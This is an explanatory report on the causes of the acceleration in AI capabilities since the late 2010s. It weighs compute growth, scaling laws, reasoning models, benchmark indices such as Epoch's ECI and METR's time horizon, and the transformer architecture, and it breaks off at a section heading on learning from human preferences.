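# What has driven the acceleration in AI progress since the late 2010s

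## What sped up, and how it is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do tasks that normally require human thought, such as translating a letter, proving a theorem or repairing software. Since the early 2010s, most of the field has worked with neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. During training, an algorithm uses a large set of examples to adjust these numbers little by little and reduce the program's errors. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained this way to predict text. They can then answer questions, write code and, with suitable tools, carry out long tasks on a computer.

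In 2019 the best AI systems could manage software tasks that take a skilled person about two seconds. By April 2026 the best could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person roughly 17 hours, according to Globaia, whose online dashboard redraws data from several research groups. That figure is beyond the range in which the test is reliable. On several measures, the pace of improvement also rose in 2024.

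Researchers disagree about what caused the acceleration. Some credit computing power, some credit better methods and data, and others point to a loop in which each gain brings in the money, chips, people and AI help for the next. They also disagree about whether anyone planned this course or it resulted from many separate choices. All of these arguments depend on what sped up, by how much and when, and the answers vary by measure.

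### The inputs

Five inputs go into a new model. Compute is the arithmetic that chips perform, and training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train one model. Methods are the design of the network and the procedure for training it. Data are the examples the model learns from, which consist of text, code, images and, more recently, large sets of problems with checkable answers. Research effort is the working time of scientists and engineers, who also need chips for experiments. Money pays for the chips, buildings, staff and some of the data, so it limits the other inputs, though it cannot directly buy methods that have not yet been discovered.

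Companies can easily count the operations they run and the dollars they spend, but better methods are harder to quantify. Researchers usually measure them by algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and two years later matches its performance with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It now needs a quarter of the compute, so algorithmic efficiency has quadrupled. If the laboratory then uses the new methods in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, its training compute has grown tenfold since the first model, and its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, has grown fortyfold. The new model should perform about as well as one trained with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP under the old methods. This calculation assumes that an efficiency gain measured at one scale holds at a larger one,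 which may not be true.

### Steady growth and acceleration

A quantity that quadruples every year grows exponentially at a steady rate. It adds more each year than the year before, and people often call that acceleration. On a logarithmic chart, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount, this growth makes a straight line. In the stricter sense, acceleration means that the growth rate itself rises and the line bends upwards. Steady exponential growth in the inputs may be enough to explain a straight line, but an upward bend requires a further change, either in the inputs or in what they yield.

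Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total looks fairly straight on a logarithmic chart, but it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold in early 2026. Neither of the two main companies needed to speed up for this to happen. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total's growth rate moved towards Anthropic's as Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

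For training compute, acceleration means a shorter doubling time, and the clearest case came well before 2024. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022), which covered a longer period and more models, found a doubling time of roughly 20 months before 2010, in line with improvements in chips, and about six months afterwards. It also identified a separate group of large-scale training runs by companies, beginning in late 2015, that each used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of the time.

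Training compute has grown fast since then but, judging by broad averages, fairly evenly. Globaia, drawing on compilations of model data, gives growth of about fourfold a year since 2010 and fivefold a year since 2020. The same page also gives a doubling time of nine months since 2020, but that would be only 2.5-fold a year, which does not fit the page's own total of more than 10,000-fold over the period. Averages over so many years could hide a short burst, but they show no sign of a second break in training compute like the one that appears in capability measures in 2024.

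### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the break of 2024

Researchers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with a score. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that all good models score near full marks and the test no longer distinguishes between them. A chart of progress from 2022 to 2026 therefore has to combine several tests.

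The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this through overlaps. If models A and B both took an old test, and B and C both took a harder new one, then C's position relative to A can be worked out even though the two never faced the same problems. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each benchmark and estimates all the curves and all the models together. In symbols, the expected score of model *i* on benchmark *j* is

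σ(*a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here *θ* is the model's capability, *b* the benchmark's difficulty and *a* the steepness of its curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score one half. The difficulties come from the fit and are not set by hand. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a score.

The scale is arbitrary, because adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (an Anthropic model of June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (an OpenAI model of August 2025) at 150 by convention. Progress on this scale is steady when the number of points gained each year stays constant, and it accelerates when that number rises.

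Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 and found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI calls this a 90 per cent acceleration. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through intermediate steps before they answer. They learn to do this largely by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success.

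The index's scale is arbitrary, but stretching or shifting it would change the slopes before and after the break by the same factor, so "nearly twice as fast" would still hold. The comparison would not hold if the scale were uneven, with ten points near 150 standing for a smaller real gain than ten points near 120. Epoch intends equal steps to be equally impressive, but this depends on the form of the model and can't be checked from the index alone. METR's time horizon, measured in hours of human work, provides a partial outside check. When the index came out, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of that horizon. At that rate, 8 points a year would mean a doubling every seven and a half months, and 15 points a year would mean a doubling every four. METR's own results, set out below, are of similar magnitude.

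The break date is a weaker point. The following scores come from a later page by Epoch AI, with data into August 2026.

| Release | Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | fixed |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
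| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | fixed |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which were released 13 months apart. The slope of 8 points a year before the break therefore comes mostly from the models of 2021 and 2022, and Epoch advises caution with scores from before 2023. One of the earliest scores, for Google's GLaM of December 2021, has an uncertainty interval 27 points wide. If the series had begun with GPT-4, the earlier pace would have been little more than one point a year, and the acceleration would have looked much larger. The finding that progress was faster after the spring of 2024 is therefore fairly reliable, but the estimate that the pace nearly doubled is not.

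The later page divides the models by type, not by date. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. This division moves the break by five months and seems to tie it to reasoning, but the record-setting models without reasoning also began to improve faster. From GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.5, they gained 10 points in under eleven months, after that flat first year. The 2024 acceleration was probably not confined to the models that Epoch classifies as reasoning models.

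Claude Fable 5 still had the highest score on Epoch's page, 162.5, when the page's data ended, and the frontier had risen by less than one point since April. Globaia gives a much higher figure for November 2026, 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. At 14 points a year from June, the frontier would have reached only about 168. Subtracting Epoch's figure from Globaia's would be misleading, however, because Epoch refits the whole index whenever it adds models or tests, which changes old scores. Globaia's series starts with GPT-4 at 122, four points below the Epoch table, although both fix the same two models at 130 and 150. It is possible that progress sped up in the autumn. METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic supports this, finding that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. The 174 should be treated as provisional until Epoch's own series includes scores for the earlier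 models from the same fit.

The choice of tests can change a composite score considerably, as happened that September on a rival index by the firm Artificial Analysis. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report, Claude Fable 5.1 began with 66 points and GPT-6 Astra with 61. The firm then changed the mix of tests twice within about a week, and the scores fell to 57 and 55, then to 53 each, although neither model had changed. Epoch's joint fit partly guards against this by re-scoring old models along with new ones, but its scores still depend on which tests are included.

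A single number also hides differences between fields. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that Anthropic's models are consistently stronger on software and weaker on mathematics than their general scores suggest. Some developers also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which raises the score more than it raises general ability. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone may download, do so more aggressively. If such tuning increased after 2024, part of the measured acceleration would be an artefact, but the index alone cannot show whether this happened.

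### Four metrics and eight curves

Two lines will fit a set of points more closely than one, so a break in the trend found by eye, or even by least squares, proves little. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a stricter test. It fits eight curves to each of four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which a model has five attempts to submit working code. The slowest curve is a single straight line. Others allow a change of slope, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, or a gradual upward bend. The fastest is a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date.

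Epoch then tested how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. It fitted the curve to the early part of the record, measured its errors on later models, added one more observation and repeated this. The main measure was the average error over the following six months. A curve with unnecessary bends tends to predict badly because it fits noise in the early points. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, one of them meant to keep more frequent releases from looking like faster progress, and checked whether removing any one observation would change which curve came out best.

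The single straight line fit less well than the alternatives on three of the four metrics. The best fit across those three was a pair of separate lines, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and a slope two to three times as steep afterwards. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual metrics, and Epoch concludes that it cannot pin down a precise growth rate. The data up to spring 2026 leave open whether progress sped up once and then became steady again, as two straight lines describe, or keeps speeding up, as a hyperbola or an exponential curve describes. The difference matters for identifying the causes, because one might expect continued acceleration if the inputs reinforce one another.

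WeirdML V2 was the exception, and a single line fitted its results best. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted work under the test's tight limits, which allow few attempts and no outside tools. Another possible explanation is that the test has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to reveal a break. The three metrics that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Reinforcement learning works most easily in those fields, and the laboratories chose to improve their models there. The study is good evidence of acceleration in those fields, but it leaves open whether progress has also accelerated in work whose quality is a matter of judgement.

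### METR's time horizon

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a more natural unit, the time a task takes a human expert. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI system six times on every task, then fits a logistic curve of the chance of success against the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses one half.

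The time horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the AI runs. The AI usually finishes several times faster than a human. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. Models are more reliable on much shorter tasks. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the horizons at 80 per cent success were roughly a fifth of those at 50 per cent.

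Steady progress on this measure means a constant doubling time. The original paper found one of about seven months over 2019–2025, and an exponential curve fitted the record much better than a hyperbola did. In March 2025, then, the evidence for acceleration was slight. It grew as the models of that year came in. METR (2026) revised the estimates in January with a larger set of tasks and obtained these doubling times:

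| Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | about 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | about 7-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | about 17-fold |

The yearly factors are calculated from the doubling times. The last of the three rows is the least certain, because it is based on the fewest models and METR gives no interval for it. On the older set of tasks, the doubling time for the same period was 109 days, which is about tenfold growth a year rather than seventeenfold. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, which made the trend steeper. METR acknowledges this and describes the trend as somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. On both sets, however, later starting dates give shorter doubling times.

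The measured acceleration also depends on which periods are compared. A fall from 196 days to 89 means the pace more than doubled, yet Epoch AI finds an acceleration of only 40 per cent in METR's data, with the break in October 2024. METR's 196-day figure covers the whole period since 2019 and its 89-day figure covers only part of it, while Epoch compares the pace before and after the break. Both comparisons are valid, but they give very different impressions of what happened in 2024.

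The test suite has too few long tasks to measure the strongest models accurately. The January suite held 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31, and the other lengths are estimates. Placing a model's 50 per cent point accurately requires enough tasks on both sides of it, including long ones that the model fails, and the strongest models now fail few. For Claude Opus 4.5, with an estimate of 320 minutes, the interval already ran from 170 to 729. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it attached a notice, still displayed, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Above that level, the chart can show that a model is very capable but not whether the doubling time is still getting shorter, so the measure is least useful for the most recent part of the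 acceleration.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people whose times served as the human baseline knew little about the project beforehand, much like new employees. AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and their results fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. METR's follow-up work found similar exponential growth in other fields, from very different starting levels. This supports the idea that steady rapid progress extends beyond software, but does not establish that the 2024 acceleration does.

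## The view that computing power drove the gains

Many people in the industry attribute the past decade's progress in AI to training larger networks on more data with more computing power. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told the podcast Cheeky Pint that "fundamentally, it is about compute", as long as there is an algorithm that can make use of it. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) similarly attributes recent systems more to size than to scientific breakthroughs. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on an estimated 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and GPT-4, four years later, on almost 13 trillion.

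### Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"

The best-known statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that researchers tend to treat their computing power as fixed, so they improve a program by building in what people already know about the problem. This works for a while, but the cost of computation falls exponentially, and far more of it becomes available within a little more than the length of a typical project. A general method that can use the extra computation then overtakes the specialised one. Sutton names two such methods: search, in which a program explores many possible moves or answers, and learning, in which it adjusts itself from data.

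He draws his examples from four fields. In chess, most researchers had tried to capture how strong players understand the game, and they were dismayed when a machine relying on massive, deep search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. About twenty years later, Go researchers' great effort to avoid search by using human knowledge of the game lost its value once programs combined large-scale search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical models that did more computation beat programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks that learn their own features from images replaced the rules programmers had written for finding edges and shapes.

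Language models came after most of this history and fit its pattern well. As Econlib notes in a 2026 rereading of the essay, earlier language programs relied on grammatical rules and symbolic structure, while GPT-3 and its successors used a generic design with vast amounts of data and compute.

Sutton thinks methods matter, but that the ones worth finding are those that keep improving as computation grows. His four cases are successes chosen with hindsight, and they don't show how much better a program becomes with ten times the compute. Scaling laws provide that figure.

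### Scaling laws

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in a text. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) on datasets of up to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell as a power law, meaning that each time an input was multiplied by a given factor, the loss was multiplied by another fixed factor. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95, and using ten times the compute, spent in the best way, multiplied it by about 0.89. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude.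 Varying the ratio of the network's width to its depth fortyfold changed the loss by only a few per cent. For those who credit compute, this was strong evidence, because scale had a large and predictable effect while a design choice that had occupied many researchers made little difference.

A simple approximation connects compute to the other two quantities. To process one token, a network performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2*N* operations for a model with *N* parameters. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again. Training therefore costs about 6*N* operations per token, and for *D* tokens the total is

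*C* ≈ 6*ND*.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer has to choose between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into model size, because larger models learn more from each token. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much data. Over the next two years, developers built very large models and kept the training data at around 300 billion tokens.

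In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and concluded instead that size and data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. They attributed the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which makes adjustments to the model smaller as training proceeds. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their runs, but the loss partway through a long schedule is higher than it would be at the end of a run planned to stop there. Many of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained were also very small.

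To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and 1.4 trillion training tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0 per cent. Since both models used the same amount of compute, the gain came from rebalancing size and data.

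The Chinchilla formula for the loss is

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ.

The first term, *E*, is the error that even a perfect model would make, because people's writing is not fully predictable. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from its limited training text. If a developer increases only the model's size or only the amount of text, the error term for the other stays the same and soon accounts for most of the remaining error.

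### What ten times the compute buys

The coefficients first published for this formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, as one of its lead authors later confirmed, and rounding in the printed paper had made the fit worse. The published version implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The corrected version agrees with 20:

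*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*⁰·³⁴⁷⁸ + 2085.43/*D*⁰·³⁶⁵⁸.

Starting from Chinchilla and raising size and data equally gives these results:

| | Chinchilla | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion | 700 billion |
| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Floor | 1.817 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Error from size | 0.081 | 0.055 | 0.037 |
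| Error from data | 0.075 | 0.049 | 0.032 |
| Loss | 1.974 | 1.921 | 1.886 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.053, or 2.7 per cent, and the second lowers it by 0.035. The first increase raises the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives the right token from 13.9 to 14.6 per cent. Each tenfold increase removes about a third of the error above the floor, which is the only part that more compute can remove, though the overall gain seems small.

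The exact figures depend on the fit. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refits 217 of the smaller Chinchilla runs and obtains a higher floor, about 1.9. With its coefficients, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.042 instead of 0.053. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that usually predicts better. When the formulas were fitted to a restricted set of runs, the new formula's error on the most distant predictions was about a sixth of Chinchilla's, but with a full set the errors were nearly equal. In all these fits, more compute lowers the loss with diminishing returns. They are less reliable for predicting the loss of models trained with hundreds of times more compute than Chinchilla.

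### Where the growth in compute came from

If returns to compute diminish, steady gains require compute to grow exponentially, and it has. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90 per cent interval for the annual growth is fourfold to sixfold.

Growth in compute can come from using more chips, using faster chips or running them for longer. Epoch AI estimated each of these for large models since 2018:

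| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50–1.91 | about two fifths |
| Longer training runs | 1.53-fold | 1.37–1.71 | about a third |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 1.36–1.48 | about a quarter |

The three medians multiply to 3.6-fold growth a year, a little less than the 4.2-fold measured directly, because some models lack one or more of the figures. Better use of each chip's capacity may have added a little, but only 22 models had data on it.

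The same growth can be split into higher spending and cheaper computation. According to Epoch's November 2026 figures, the cost of training rose 3.5-fold a year and the computing performance that a dollar buys rose 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these give 5.2-fold growth, close to the measured fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the increase and cheaper computation for one quarter. Longer training runs count mostly as higher spending, because using the same chips for twice as long costs roughly twice as much. The estimates cover somewhat different periods, and performance per dollar rose unevenly. It was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over.

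Training compute grew mainly because frontier developers were willing to spend more, whereas Sutton attributed the abundance of computation to its falling cost. If developers had kept their budgets constant, cheaper chips alone would have raised training compute by about half each year, not fivefold.

Developers cannot keep increasing training compute indefinitely through longer runs, because a run that lasts too long is overtaken by one that starts later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI therefore expects that compute growth could slow after 2027, unless developers compensate with more chips or spread training across more data centres.

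### How much compute recent models used

Outsiders know little about how much computing power developers used to train the newest models. In September 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI had estimated was still that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Fivefold annual growth would have raised the record to about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year after Grok 4, but no published figure shows whether any developer reached that level.

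OpenAI disclosed the number of chips used to train GPT-6 Astra, but not the total computation. According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company described the model as the product of its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips on which most AI training runs) in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports plans to bring 400,000 online next. Without the length of the run and the actual speed of the chips, an estimate of the total could easily be several times too high or too low. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a round number assumed for illustration, the cluster would match Grok 4's total in about two months and double it in four.

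Training compute for the best models may also have grown more slowly than training compute for the largest ones. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (September 2025) noted that most leading models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. Fivefold annual growth over that period would have meant more than fifty times as much. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform smaller rivals. This is a serious problem for the simple version of the view, because progress in capabilities sped up during the same period.

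### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

The usual reply is that the total amount of training compute doesn't show how its use shifted between the two main stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text, and the scaling laws above describe this stage. In post-training, it learns to be useful, increasingly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Until 2024, according to Epoch AI, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made it worthwhile to use far more compute for post-training, and tripling that compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute.

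A small component of training compute can grow very quickly before it has much effect on the total. One estimate that Epoch cites puts the growth of reinforcement-learning compute at tenfold every four months. If it started at one hundredth of pre-training compute, it would grow a hundredfold and match pre-training in eight months, while total training compute only doubled. If each tripling of reinforcement-learning compute continued to bring a similar gain, the result would be a burst of progress with little visible change in total training compute. This could explain why capabilities accelerated in 2024 when growth in training compute did not.

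The same explanation implies that the burst should end, because once post-training makes up a large part of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total. In September 2025 Epoch expected the rapid phase to last not much more than another year. In November 2026 its index was still rising at a steady 14 points a year. Larger training runs or better methods may have taken over by then, but the index cannot show which. The evidence on reinforcement learning is also much thinner than the evidence on pre-training. Epoch calls its figures rough, and they rest on limited data that vary by benchmark.

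Developers can also use more compute after training, when a model answers a question. A reasoning model uses about 2*N* operations for each token of its intermediate steps, so a solution of 10,000 tokens takes about ten times as much computation as one of 1,000. The model can use the extra steps to try an approach, check it and start again, which resembles the search in Sutton's chess example. TBPN Digest's *Greg Brockman traces OpenAI's journey from GPT-1 to GPT-5* (2025) summarises OpenAI's view that pre-training, reinforcement learning and answer-time compute multiply one another's effects. If so, doubling all three together would produce a larger gain than the sum of the gains from doubling each alone. OpenAI has a large interest in this strategic claim, and the digest gives no measurements to support it.

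The capacity to produce long answers has grown. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Memory, the links between chips and arithmetic speed all limit this kind of work, so counting arithmetic operations alone understates the improvement.

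### Lower error and useful ability

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, which doesn't directly measure how useful the model is. For a model pre-trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the corrected Chinchilla formula implies that a further tenfold increase in compute would lower the loss by only about 0.016. Critics can fairly ask why so small a change should matter to a lawyer or a programmer.

The loss is an average over all tokens, and many tokens are easy to predict, such as those that complete a common phrase. A small fall in the average may therefore come from a few places where the right continuation depends on following an argument or doing a calculation. Small gains also compound in long tasks. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right 80 per cent of the time completes the whole task about 11 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it succeeds about 60 per cent of the time.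 This may partly explain why abilities such as three-digit addition seemed to appear suddenly in larger models. Our World in Data notes a related argument that such jumps may depend on how researchers score the task.

There is also direct evidence that benchmark scores follow pre-training compute. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, uses eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months in 2024, so differences in method should have been small. GPT-4.5, which had roughly ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, improved on GPT-4 by at least as much as the trend across the Llama models predicted. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 on Epoch's index is about 11 points. At that rate, fivefold annual growth in compute would add about 8 points a year, and probably less, since methods also improved between the two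 models. Eight points is close to Epoch's estimate of the annual gain before 2024 and about half the annual gain since. Two models are a weak basis for an estimate, but the result fits the other evidence that pre-training compute explains the earlier trend better than it explains the acceleration.

Average scores do not measure reliability. Econlib describes a 2026 model by the economist Joshua Gans in which greater scale raises average quality but leaves unexpected failures, so a system may handle most contracts well and then misread a routine clause. Epoch AI found a similar gap in November 2026 when it gave six models real tasks from its office. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its index. More compute has reliably raised average scores, but the scaling laws do not predict which tasks a model will be able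 to do or when it can work unsupervised.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Critics of this view find their best counterexample in OpenAI's 2025 releases. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Yet GPT-5 scored about 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the Epoch index.

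OpenAI had to train GPT-4.5 across several clusters because no single one had enough compute, according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. The model was better than GPT-4, but Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

Epoch roughly estimates that new reasoning techniques used in post-training let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. A model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could be matched for about $22 million in total. By Epoch's account, OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, training problems and time while competitors were catching up, so it chose to do as much post-training as it could on a smaller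 model.

A second part of the reply is that the final training run uses only a fraction of the compute that goes into a model. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and the company's projected spending on research compute, including final runs, rose from about $5 billion that year to about $9 billion in 2025. When experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5. But if every discovery that needed experiments counts as a product of compute, almost no improvement in method could be evidence against the view. The tenfold saving came from a new technique, regardless of how much compute it took to find.

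In September 2025 Epoch also predicted that the next flagship GPT would use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training would soon be too large to expand without expanding the whole run. A year later OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had come from its largest run so far, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* placed the model at the top of its index with 166 points. The return to larger runs supports the view that GPT-5 was a temporary exception to scaling rather than the end of it. It does not show how much of the gain came from compute, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research in both pre-training and reinforcement learning and gives no breakdown. Astra also led Claude Fable 5.1 by only two points and still trailed it on software engineering.

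## The view that better methods and data drove the gains

GPT-5 outscored GPT-4.5 although it very likely took less training compute, and people who credit methods and data see the same pattern throughout the past decade. On this view, chips only carry out a procedure, so someone has to find one that uses them well, and compute could grow so fast because researchers kept finding worthwhile ways to use it. Data are also a large part of the argument. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 essay on how laboratories improve their models, calls data research the foundation of progress in methods and repeats a saying from the field that machine learning has no new ideas, only new datasets.

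### The transformer

Before 2017, the leading language programs used recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of it, a list of numbers called the hidden state. If *e*ₜ is the list of numbers that represents token *t*, the state after that token is

*h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *e*ₜ).

A computer can work out all the *e*'s at once, but as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, it needs *h*₁ before it can compute *h*₂, and *h*₂ before *h*₃. A passage of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 steps in a row, and calculating how to adjust the network means going back through those steps in reverse order. More chips can process more passages at the same time, but they can't reduce the number of steps each passage takes. The summary also tends to lose what came early in the text.

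Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence. Their network, the transformer, lets each position in a text draw directly on the others through a mechanism called attention. For every token it computes a query, a key and a value, each of them a list of numbers. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. For all positions together,

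attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*) *V*,

where each row of *Q*, *K* and *V* belongs to one position, *d* is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that produces the weights. Within a layer, no position has to wait for the result at another, so the chips can do the whole calculation as a few multiplications of large matrices. Extra numbers added to each token record its place in the order.

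During training, the full text already exists, so a transformer can predict the second, third and thousandth tokens of a passage at the same time, while a mask hides later tokens from each prediction. When it writes an answer, it still produces tokens one at a time.

Attention compares all pairs of positions, so a passage of 1,000 tokens needs about a million comparisons and one of 2,000 needs about four million. On long texts a transformer may do more arithmetic than a recurrent network, but it can spread that arithmetic over many chips. On a standard test of English-to-German translation, Vaswani and colleagues scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. That was over two points better than the previous best systems, after much less training time. According to *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022), parallel training made it efficient to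 train language models on huge amounts of text.

Kaplan and colleagues' finding that a network's shape hardly matters is not evidence against this view, because they were varying the shape of transformers. Choosing the transformer over other designs mattered a great deal, but it mattered most to developers with many chips, and the transformer is the sort of general method that Sutton recommends. Without it, or another design that trains in parallel, developers would have struggled to use the chips they bought for language models after 2018.

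### Learning from human preferences

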